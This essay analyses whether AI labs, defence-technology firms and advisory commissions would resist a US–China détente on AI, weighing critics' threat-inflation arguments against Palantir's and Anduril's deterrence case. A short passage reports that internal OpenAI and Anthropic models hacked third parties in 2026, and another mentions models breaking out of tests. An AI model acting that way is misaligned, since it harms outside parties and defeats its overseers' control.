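# Would AI Firms and Their Advisers Oppose a US–China Détente on AI?

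## The companies, the commissions and what a détente on AI would involve

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, make the chips it runs on and put it to the best military use. American companies supply most of what the US needs to compete, and some of their executives have sat on official bodies that advise Congress and the president about China. Critics of the industry infer that these executives profit from the rivalry and would work against any easing of it. Whether they would depends a good deal on the company and the kind of easing.

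Historians use the word détente mainly for the relaxation of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. An AI détente would be an agreed easing of US–China rivalry over AI.

### The actors

Defence-technology firms are newer, usually venture-backed companies that sell software or autonomous systems to the military. Palantir sells software that combines data from many sources for analysts and commanders. Anduril builds drones, sensors and the software that controls them. Scale AI prepares data for training AI models and has also taken on Pentagon work.

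Frontier labs train the most capable general-purpose models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their revenue comes from businesses and consumers, though all three also have national security customers. Their best models are closed, meaning customers pay for access but cannot download them.

Chip and open-model companies want as many buyers and users in as many countries as possible. Nvidia designs the chips used to train most large models. Meta has released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Hugging Face runs the main platform for sharing them.

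The two relevant commissions could recommend policy but not make it. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its fifteen members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. It delivered its final report in 2021 and then closed. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a standing body that reports every year, and the leaders of both parties in Congress choose its twelve members. In 2024 it urged Congress to fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks.

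### Three forms of détente

The Cold War offers a rough model for each form an AI détente might take. In 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, which limited neither side's weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union bought large quantities of American grain. The same year the two governments signed a treaty restricting missile defences, and each relied on its own satellites to check whether the other complied.

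An incident channel, the counterpart of the hotline, lets two governments warn each other of dangerous AI events without limiting what either may build, such as the notification mechanism that the US Treasury proposed to China in September 2026. A trade opening loosens restrictions on selling chips, models or services between the two countries, as when the US government licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Verified limits are restrictions on developing or using AI that each side can check the other is following. None exist yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined one route to them at the UN Security Council in September, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then systems for checking that governments keep their word.

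A company can favor one of these measures and oppose another. Nvidia would sell more chips after a trade opening, but a verified cap on training compute would reduce demand for its best products everywhere. A lab with closed models has almost the opposite interests. A trade opening in chips would strengthen its Chinese competitors, while limits on everyone would hold them back. Roytburg (2026) also pointed out, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements. But limits would also slow the growth in capability that the lab's investors are paying for, so its interest in them is mixed. A maker of autonomous drones would lose nothing from an incident channel but could lose a product line to a verified limit on autonomous weapons.

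In practice, one form of détente can lead to another. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, before the September talks, first proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings. The two sides would then define what counts as a genuine security threat, set up a working group on slowing frontier development, declare that research on controlling AI should be public, and have their presidents issue a joint statement. Only the red phone is purely an incident channel. The other steps prepare for limits, so a firm that supports the red phone may still object to the limits that could follow.

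### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments had begun talks on AI under President Biden, but the talks then lapsed. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." A two-year gap followed, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

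President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the gap. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The official American list of outcomes, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry put the result on record five days later, when its spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That announcement does not mention Bessent's protocol. Nobody signed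 anything on AI in Beijing, and the US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The two sides also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Bessent spoke of stopping the spread of powerful models to non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". *China US launch AI dialogue*, published by aisafetychina, took this phrase to leave room for a wider range of safety issues. In late August a post from the state broadcaster CCTV, quoted by the Center for American Progress, set out two conditions: the talks should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies. On 8 September Bessent dismissed a pause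 in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The first dialogue took place later that month, during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese commerce ministry's account, which places the dialogue under the existing "economic and trade consultation mechanism". After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. The setting may matter because officials who are bargaining over tariffs and chips can trade a safety measure for a commercial one, or withhold it to get one. Brookings listed the dialogue's relationship to chip export controls among the issues still to settle.

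Trump publicly rejected shared rules. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have no part in any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before receiving Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Department of Justice. Later that day, standing next to Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's account of China's position.

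The summit nevertheless produced the best-documented result of the year. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same commitments but uses the term AI, so the two governments presumably agreed on them. But they had only agreed to set up the incident channel, and neither text mentions a signed document. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

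The September announcements only partly met the think tank's five proposals. The United States and China agreed in principle to a red phone and set a date for another meeting, but the two announcements do not define a security threat, set up a working group on slowing development or include a commitment to publish safety research. A week later Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. On that occasion he announced a voluntary domestic accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies.

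In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would move forward at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still not publicly known who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. The missing threshold is a real weakness because, if the two governments have not settled which events they must report, silence from one could mean either that nothing has happened or that it has chosen not to tell. The channel also depends on companies, since the people running a test are usually the first to learn that a model has broken out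 of it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the wider gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A meeting between the two and Vladimir Putin produced a joint declaration but no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The Chinese readout does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had named November for it.

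A day later, Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans in charge of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. By the end of the interview, he was saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first commitment is much broader, since it would cover even a single drone choosing a target. Under the second, a general could approve an offensive and then let machines pick every target in it.

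The Chinese readout contains no military agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control, so it does not settle which version is right. The understanding therefore rests on one official's description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would be hard to check even with a clear text. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show whether a person approves a drone's strikes, because that depends on software that no outsider sees.

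The United States and China are some way from inspecting each other's laboratories to verify limits on civilian models, because neither government has decided who inspects its own. In the United States, no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in China.

By early December 2026, diplomacy had produced an incident channel that both governments had announced and a military understanding that only one of them had described. Neither had a published way to verify compliance. Trade relations had, if anything, worsened, since the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

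### Interest, statement and conduct

Whether a company would oppose any of this is partly a question of motives, which are easy to allege. Motives can include an interest, meaning what a person or firm stands to gain or lose from a policy, and a conviction that the policy is right. Contracts, revenues and shareholdings show the interest. Speeches and testimony show only what people say they believe, and when saying it is also good for business, an outsider cannot tell whether they are sincere.

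An executive who sells drones to the Pentagon may argue that a strong military deters China, which helps the business. But a person who already held that view would have had a good reason to go into the drone business, so one would expect income and opinion to match whether or not the income shaped the opinion. Dates can help a little, because a financial stake explains less about a view that predates it. Most of the useful evidence, though, comes from occasions when a firm's stated views conflict with its financial interests and it has to choose between them.

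In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties, and both paused training on new models. They largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, and neither adopted a formal pause. Halting training costs money, so the decision is some evidence that the companies are willing to slow down. The evidence is weak, though, because a company whose model has just hacked someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while, whatever it believes about the future of AI.

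Anthropic also said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow down when needed. The condition that others must slow down too seems reasonable, since a lab that stops alone may lose its place without making anyone safer, but it also lets the lab carry on as before until somebody else acts. While the US president rejects shared rules, labs risk little by endorsing them. Their endorsement would be good evidence of conviction only if a government offered a real limit and the labs helped to bring it about despite some disadvantage to themselves.

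Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that keeps such a limit now risks losing the business, so keeping it is better evidence of commitment to a stated principle than any speech. Dropping the limit is harder to interpret. The company may have put money first, or its leaders may sincerely think they can do more good as a supplier than as a critic.

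Commission members rarely face such a public choice. The relevant evidence for them is whether they held stakes in companies that their recommendations would help, whether they disclosed or sold those stakes, and whether they ever backed a recommendation that would have cost them money.

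## The critics' case that AI firms profit from rivalry and would resist its end

Most people who suspect AI companies of prolonging the rivalry with China came to the question through work on other subjects. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (April 2023) is mainly about domestic regulation of large technology companies. Toh and Ayoub (2026) study how the Pentagon buys software and weapons in *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. The historian Glickman (2025) focuses mainly on investors and industrial policy in *The War Over Defense Tech*. The anthropologist Roberto González has the same focus in his 2024 paper on Silicon Valley and the military for Brown University's Costs of War project.

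Together, the critics describe something like a loop. A threat from China justifies military spending, which builds companies that need more of it. Those companies help fund and staff the bodies that assess the threat, and the industry also invokes the threat to fend off regulation. If the loop works as described, an easing of the rivalry would hurt the companies in several ways, giving them good reason to resist it.

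### Eisenhower's warning and threat inflation

President Dwight Eisenhower gave the argument its best-known form in his farewell address of January 1961. He said that the Cold War had compelled the United States to create its first permanent arms industry, and he warned against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of what he called the military-industrial complex. Eisenhower did not think anyone had invented the Soviet threat, which he described in stark terms in the same speech. Such influence can grow unsought, without anyone plotting, because the manufacturer, the general and the member of Congress with a factory in the district each have their own reasons to want the next weapon.

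Political scientists later studied a narrower problem, threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports. A standard example is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when American politicians and Air Force officers claimed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Much of the later literature is about the 2003 Iraq war. Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article on that war put much of the blame on the Bush administration's control of intelligence and on the failure of the press and the opposition to challenge it. Officials can evidently inflate a threat without industry's help, so an exaggerated account of China would not by itself show that companies were behind it.

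### How the loop works

China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American companies soon began citing Chinese ambitions when they asked for money. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, describes an early case reported by the New Yorker. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the lab would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

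Defence suppliers made similar appeals. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, opened a 2024 manifesto by declaring a national emergency. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The timing fits the critics' account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that officials were already alarmed. Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, was asking technology companies for help against China in 2019.

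Defence spending creates companies that depend on it continuing. Toh and Ayoub found that Palantir and Anduril had increased their defence revenue faster than nearly all other large contractors, and that investors value both companies on the expectation of much more. Palantir first made a profit in 2022 because of a surge in military work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Its battlefield software has since become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget.

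González argued that venture and private equity funds, along with the large technology companies, were creating a new political economy of defence. Glickman estimates that venture funds put $130 billion into the sector between 2021 and 2024. Such funds expect many of their investments to fail and need a few to grow enormously, so steady orders from the Pentagon are not enough. Glickman quotes the scholar Elke Schwarz, who thinks the best catalyst for such growth is perhaps "war, or at least the embrace of its possibility".

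Glickman cites America's Frontier Fund, a venture firm backed by Eric Schmidt and Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel. In 2023 one of its representatives told investors that its holdings would go up tenfold "overnight" if there were a "kinetic event in the Pacific", meaning fighting, most likely over Taiwan. The remark is good evidence that the fund had a financial interest in such a conflict, since the fund itself was advertising it, but it isn't evidence that anyone there wanted a war or tried to bring one about. People raising money also tend to exaggerate what their investments will be worth.

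The critics can also cite past cases in which easing tensions hurt the defence industry. Détente with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, the winding down of the Vietnam War and a campaign to turn industry to civilian uses all helped to shrink American defence spending. The end of the Cold War hurt the industry far more. Procurement fell by 60 percent between 1989 and 1997, and at a Pentagon dinner in 1993 officials told the heads of the big contractors to expect some companies to go out of business. Norman Augustine, who ran Lockheed Martin, estimated in 1995 that three-quarters of defence firms had disappeared within a decade.

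The surviving firms then merged, and Augustine successfully lobbied for federal subsidies for the mergers and for arms exports, especially to new NATO members. The industry had lost heavily from peace and turned to Washington to make up the loss. But it had not been able to prevent the peace, and Lockheed Martin's share price later nearly doubled in two years.

The next part of the loop concerns who assesses the threat. The main example is the NSCAI, which Schmidt chaired and which called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021. When the commission closed, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led it together, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded body with the same stated goals. The AI Now Institute sees this as the moment when talk of a race became institutionalized. In 2022 the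 new body warned that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the contest. Critics also point to the former Anduril and Scale AI executives who now hold senior posts in the Army and the White House.

But a funder doesn't necessarily decide what the research it pays for finds, as Transformer's own case illustrates. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to researchers at RAND and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both of which had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. It also discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder. A reader who dismissed the RAND researchers because of their funding would have to dismiss Transformer's criticism of them too.

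### The race as a shield against regulation

The last part of the loop is the best documented, and the AI Now Institute did much of the early work on it. The institute argues that once politicians see AI companies as national assets in a contest with China, any rule that burdens the companies looks like help for China. In the institute's *Big Tech Enters the War Business*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls the companies' patriotic language "simply a cover" for gathering more power and funding. That language lets them present themselves as, in the institute's phrase, "too strategically important to fail".

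AI Now traces the argument through three areas of policy, beginning with competition law. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared answer to calls for breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made much the same point in 2019. In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security risks of four competition bills in the House. Some of its objections were reasonable, such as that one bill would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to.

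Business leaders have raised the same objection to privacy rules. Zuckerberg told senators that requiring consent for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, and in 2022 an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce used the AI race to argue against parts of a federal privacy bill. The third area is public money, where companies cite the race as a reason for large-scale government support of AI.

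Firms have since applied the argument to AI safety. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. Critics still use the label. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) calls the story a "convenient shield".

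AI Now's best reply is that China regulates its own technology companies. Beijing had taken tough antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent and passed a growing body of data protection law, while the United States still had no general federal privacy statute. AI Now does not claim that Chinese privacy law is adequate or well enforced. But if the Chinese government thinks it can restrain its largest companies and still compete, American companies need to give more support for their claim that the United States cannot do the same. The argument works even if China is as dangerous as the companies say, because a policy proposed in response to a real threat can still be a bad one.

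Toh and Ayoub describe a military version of the shield. Since 1962 a federal law has required many contractors to certify their costs, so that the Pentagon can tell whether a price is fair when there is little competition. Congress has raised the threshold from $100,000 to $10 million per contract and exempted companies that are new to defence work. The Pentagon now wants to apply the law even less often, which its leaders justify by the need for speed. The companies have a better case here than Facebook did, since heavy paperwork can keep newcomers out. Toh and Ayoub answer that contractors collect most of this information anyway, and that the law matters most when the military has only one supplier.

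### Whether profit explains the belief

None of this shows that the companies talk about China because it is profitable. Some may be seeking contracts because they think the threat is real, and there is decent evidence that the military's need for new technology predates them. On 10 September 2001, two years before Palantir existed, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that Pentagon rules had become so burdensome that many businesses stayed away. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that defence leaders under many administrations had known the military was behind the commercial sector in technology. She blamed the delay largely on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Dumbacher is a former director at In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm and an early backer of Palantir, so she is not a complete outsider, but Rumsfeld's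 speech supports her account.

The war in Ukraine then showed that armies really do need drones, but it also gave reason to doubt the companies' claims about their own products. Glickman reports that Ukrainian troops found American drones fragile and easy to jam, and often preferred cheaper Chinese and Ukrainian ones.

The motives of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, are harder to judge. In 2024 he published a long essay arguing that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI, and shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund. According to Jacobin, the fund was worth $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026. Critics see this as profiting from a scare. But he stated his view before he had the fund, and someone who believed that forecast would be expected to bet on it. The fund invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would gain from an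 AI boom whether or not Washington and Beijing got along. Still, once the money was invested, he had a financial reason not to change his mind.

Whether the threat is inflated depends on which threat one means. Transformer makes a good case that the Chinese state is not racing towards AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore how to develop AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power for it. This counts against claims like the one Altman made in 2017. It is much weaker evidence about drones, targeting software or cyberattacks, which are closer to the Pentagon's concerns, and Chinese laboratories could catch up with American ones without a state programme to build AGI. The critics' case is therefore stronger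 against the frontier labs than against Palantir and Anduril.

A more awkward problem for the critics is that the industry is divided. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic wants the controls tightened, and each presents its position as the way to beat China. Toh and Ayoub even include the relaxation of chip controls in their list of ways President Trump has sided with the technology industry. On chip controls, at least, a powerful part of the industry sought and got less confrontation.

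Few companies take part in the whole loop, either. When Zuckerberg warned senators about China in 2018, Facebook made its money from advertising, and Palantir has never had to worry much about being broken up. Andreessen Horowitz probably comes closest to the critics' description. It invests in defence start-ups, campaigns against AI regulation and helped launch a political fund that opposes policies it says would help China take the lead.

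Critics usually reply that motives are beside the point. Transformer accepts that some who warn about China are "true believers with legitimate concerns" but objects to the consequences of the warnings, whoever gives them. This is close to what Eisenhower meant by influence that nobody sought. Toh and Ayoub's work suggests a stronger reply, that a serious threat makes independent judgement more important. The Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret, suppliers treat much of their technology as proprietary, and the department has cut back its own testing. As a result, a system's sellers are often the people best placed to say whether it is needed and whether it works.

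This is a convincing argument for outside testing and for publishing more about contracts. It does not show that companies would resist a détente, because that claim does depend on motives. Someone who sincerely fears China should be relieved by an agreement that made China less dangerous, if there were some way to check it, whereas a company that needs the threat would look for reasons to doubt the agreement.

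### What the critics should expect from each form of détente

A US–China hotline for AI incidents would not lose any company a contract. If companies care only about sales, they should be indifferent to it, or even support it because doing so makes them look responsible. But if they need the public to see China as an enemy that can't be dealt with, they would not want even a hotline.

One episode from shortly before Trump's May visit to Beijing points in the second direction. Senator Bernie Sanders had appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, responded that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Kelly was objecting to regulation more than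 diplomacy, so the episode is only suggestive. The critics would have better evidence if companies, or groups they pay for, attacked the official talks, while practical help from the labs in setting up the channel would count against their case.

The critics should expect chip companies and labs with closed models to take opposite sides on a trade opening. That split would be weak evidence for the loop, since any theory in which companies follow their own interests predicts it. Defence-technology firms would be a better test. They sell nothing to China and would lose no orders if Nvidia sold more there, so if they campaigned against a trade opening, it would be either out of conviction or because better relations would weaken the case for buying their products. If they stayed out of the argument, the critics' account of them would look overstated.

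Verified limits would be the hardest part of a détente for firms to accept, because drone makers, labs and chip companies would all stand to lose. Limits would also undercut the most useful argument against regulation at home, which is that China will not stop. So the critics should expect resistance from nearly every company, though much of it might be indirect. For example, a firm could support limits in principle but insist on a standard of proof that no inspection could meet.

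A company that warns China would cheat may be arguing in good faith, since China might cheat. The company's motives would be clearer from whether it says what evidence of compliance it would accept and whether it would let inspectors into its own laboratories. The critics would struggle to explain a frontier lab lobbying for a specific, binding limit on its best models, or a defence firm accepting a verified ban on a weapon it was already selling.

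## The defence-technology firms' case that military strength keeps the peace with China

Unlike their critics, the leaders of Palantir and Anduril think the danger of war comes from American weakness, and that a company that strengthens the armed forces helps keep the peace. They argue that China wants to be able to take Taiwan, and that the Pentagon buys weapons too slowly to convince Beijing that an invasion would fail. In their view, better software and cheap autonomous weapons would convince it, whereas holding back while China continues to arm would encourage an attack.

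The firms had published most of their case before Washington and Beijing resumed talks on AI in 2026. Anduril set out its programme in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* in 2022. Shyam Sankar wrote a manifesto for Palantir, *The Defense Reformation*, in 2024 and expanded it with a co-author into a 2026 book, *Mobilize*. *The Technological Republic* (2025), by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska, is a more philosophical book about what software companies owe their country.

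### China's intentions

Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, warned that Xi Jinping had told the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan before the end of the decade, and that Chinese shipyards were building transport vessels that could carry an invasion force. *The Defense Reformation*, which Sankar attached to the testimony, lists several setbacks: Russia took Crimea, China militarised the Spratly Islands, Iran attacked American bases, and 1,200 people died in the October 2023 attack on Israel. Sankar concludes that the West has "empirically lost deterrence".

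Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China before running Palantir's defence business, uses similar language. According to Axios' *Palantir defense head rejects complacency in AI race with China*, he counted the wars in eastern Europe and the Middle East as two failures of deterrence and said the next defence secretary would have to prevent a third in the Indo-Pacific. Karp is more pessimistic. He thought the United States would "very likely" fight China, Russia and Iran in a three-front war, according to Fortune's *The U.S. will very likely fight a 3-front war* (2024). He added that nuclear weapons deter less than they used to, because the West is very unlikely to use them and its adversaries might.

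William Burns, then the director of the CIA, made the claim about Taiwan before Palantir did. He said in 2023 that Xi had ordered the military to be ready to invade by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Deterrence works best on a leader who has not made up his mind, so the caveat helps the firms' case more than it hurts it. Sankar's list of failures is less convincing. The United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine, so better American weapons might not have stopped Russia, and Israel's far superior military technology did not deter Hamas from attacking.

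### Slow procurement

Sankar traces the weakness to the early 1990s, when the Pentagon cut its spending and defence companies merged. He writes that companies working almost entirely for the military received only 6 percent of that spending before the Berlin Wall fell, and now receive 86 percent. Most of it used to go to firms that also had other customers, such as Chrysler, which made cars and missiles.

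He blames this on the Pentagon being the only buyer. It writes detailed specifications, takes about two years to fit a new project into its budget and often pays contractors their costs plus a fee, so they gain nothing by finishing early. Firms that can make money elsewhere leave. Ball, for example, sold its aerospace business and kept making drinks cans. Anduril co-founder Stephens (2022) makes the same complaint in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, citing a Pentagon official's estimate that the United States took sixteen years on average to turn an idea into working equipment, while China took less than seven.

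The delay matters for deterrence because a war over Taiwan could outlast American supplies of missiles. In an interview with Douthat (2026), *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Anduril's president, Christian Brose, said that, going by public reports, American forces fired about eight years' worth of Tomahawk production in the opening weeks of the war with Iran. He added that the country had tripled its spending on such missiles over ten years, but output had risen by only something like 14 or 23 percent. If Chinese planners can work out when the United States will run short, they may decide that they only have to hold out until then. Sankar therefore thinks that the rate of production is a better deterrent than any stockpile, and he notes that ten weeks of fighting in Ukraine used up ten years of production.

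These figures are good evidence that the Pentagon has a problem that more money alone will not fix. The proposed remedies would also benefit the companies. Sankar says the country "must never stop producing", which would give arms makers continuing demand. Karp (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, asked Congress to raise AI's share of the Pentagon budget from 0.2 to 1 percent, or about $8.4 billion. He also wanted a law requiring the Pentagon to buy AI software from commercial suppliers whenever they had a product available.

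### Software and cheap autonomous weapons

Brose expects China to try to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan by threatening the bases, ships and aircraft carriers that American forces would depend on. Anduril wants to make those targets easier to defend and to add large numbers of robotic systems that commanders can accept losing. Its Lattice software combines data from radar, cameras and other sensors, identifies objects as birds, airliners or missiles, and can assign a weapon to them if the operator wants. A jammer called Pulsar disrupts incoming drones without using up an interceptor. The company is also building a robotic fighter to fly alongside piloted jets, which Brose says costs a fraction as much as an F-35.

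Anduril also supplies Taiwan's armed forces directly, with the US government's approval. The aim is to make the island so unpleasant to attack that Beijing never tries. Brose says the company measures its success by whether it prevents that war.

Karp calls software America's "number one advantage" over its rivals because it lets commanders understand a situation and act on it sooner. But the military needs engineers to write it, and Karp complains that too many of the best have been building photo-sharing apps. *The Technological Republic* calls for a "union of the state and the software industry". The Washington Times (2025) compared this to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which obliges private companies to work with the government, though Karp wants American companies to do so voluntarily.

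This argument depends on the equipment working and on China believing that it works. Douthat cited reports of failures, including some Anduril drones that Ukraine had stopped using. Brose disputed one report and did not address the others, saying that the company fails "every single day" and learns from it. Learning this way may help win a long war, but it would less obviously prevent one, because Chinese leaders would have to be impressed by the equipment before the fighting started. Brose also expects any new weapon to bring only a "fleeting advantage", so even a successful deterrent would need constant renewal.

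### Why restraint by one side would invite attack

In 2023 more than 33,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) conceded that their concerns were "not unjustified" but called a halt "misguided". He wrote that America's adversaries would not stop to debate the merits of military AI and would punish any American hesitation. He also argued that a country negotiates well only if it has the tools to use force and can credibly threaten to use them.

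Karp took this last point from Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped American thinking about nuclear deterrence. The essay quotes Schelling's remark that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", but leaves out the sentence before it, in which Schelling said that the other side must be able to avoid the violence by accommodation. A threat meant to deter an invasion of Taiwan will not work unless Beijing also believes that it will be left alone if it doesn't invade. Schelling went on to treat arms control as part of the same subject, and had already co-written a book on arms control in 1961.

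Karp's essay makes a fairly strong case against the United States unilaterally stopping work on military AI. If China continued, the military balance would shift in its favour, and Chinese leaders might rate their chances more highly. The essay says much less about an agreement under which both countries would stop.

To his credit, Karp acknowledged in the same piece that Palantir had a stake in the debate, and he described the company's interests and the country's as "fundamentally aligned". Critics doubt that those interests would stay aligned if the country could get safety more cheaply through an agreement.

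### A pause, autonomous weapons and the talks with China

Karp has argued both that China would cheat on a limit and that the United States is safer without any limit. Inspections that could catch cheating might persuade someone who holds the first objection, but would make no difference to someone who holds the second.

In his 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Karp said that a pause would be impossible, and also unwise because adversaries did not share American reservations. In 2026 he seemed more sympathetic to the idea. Without adversaries, he said, he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely", according to gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), which took the quotation from a commentator's post in March. The remark probably predates Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September calling for a slowdown, although Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026)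 repeated it the next day, which makes it look like a reply. The Chinese report adds that Karp equates calling for a pause with saying that the adversary should win.

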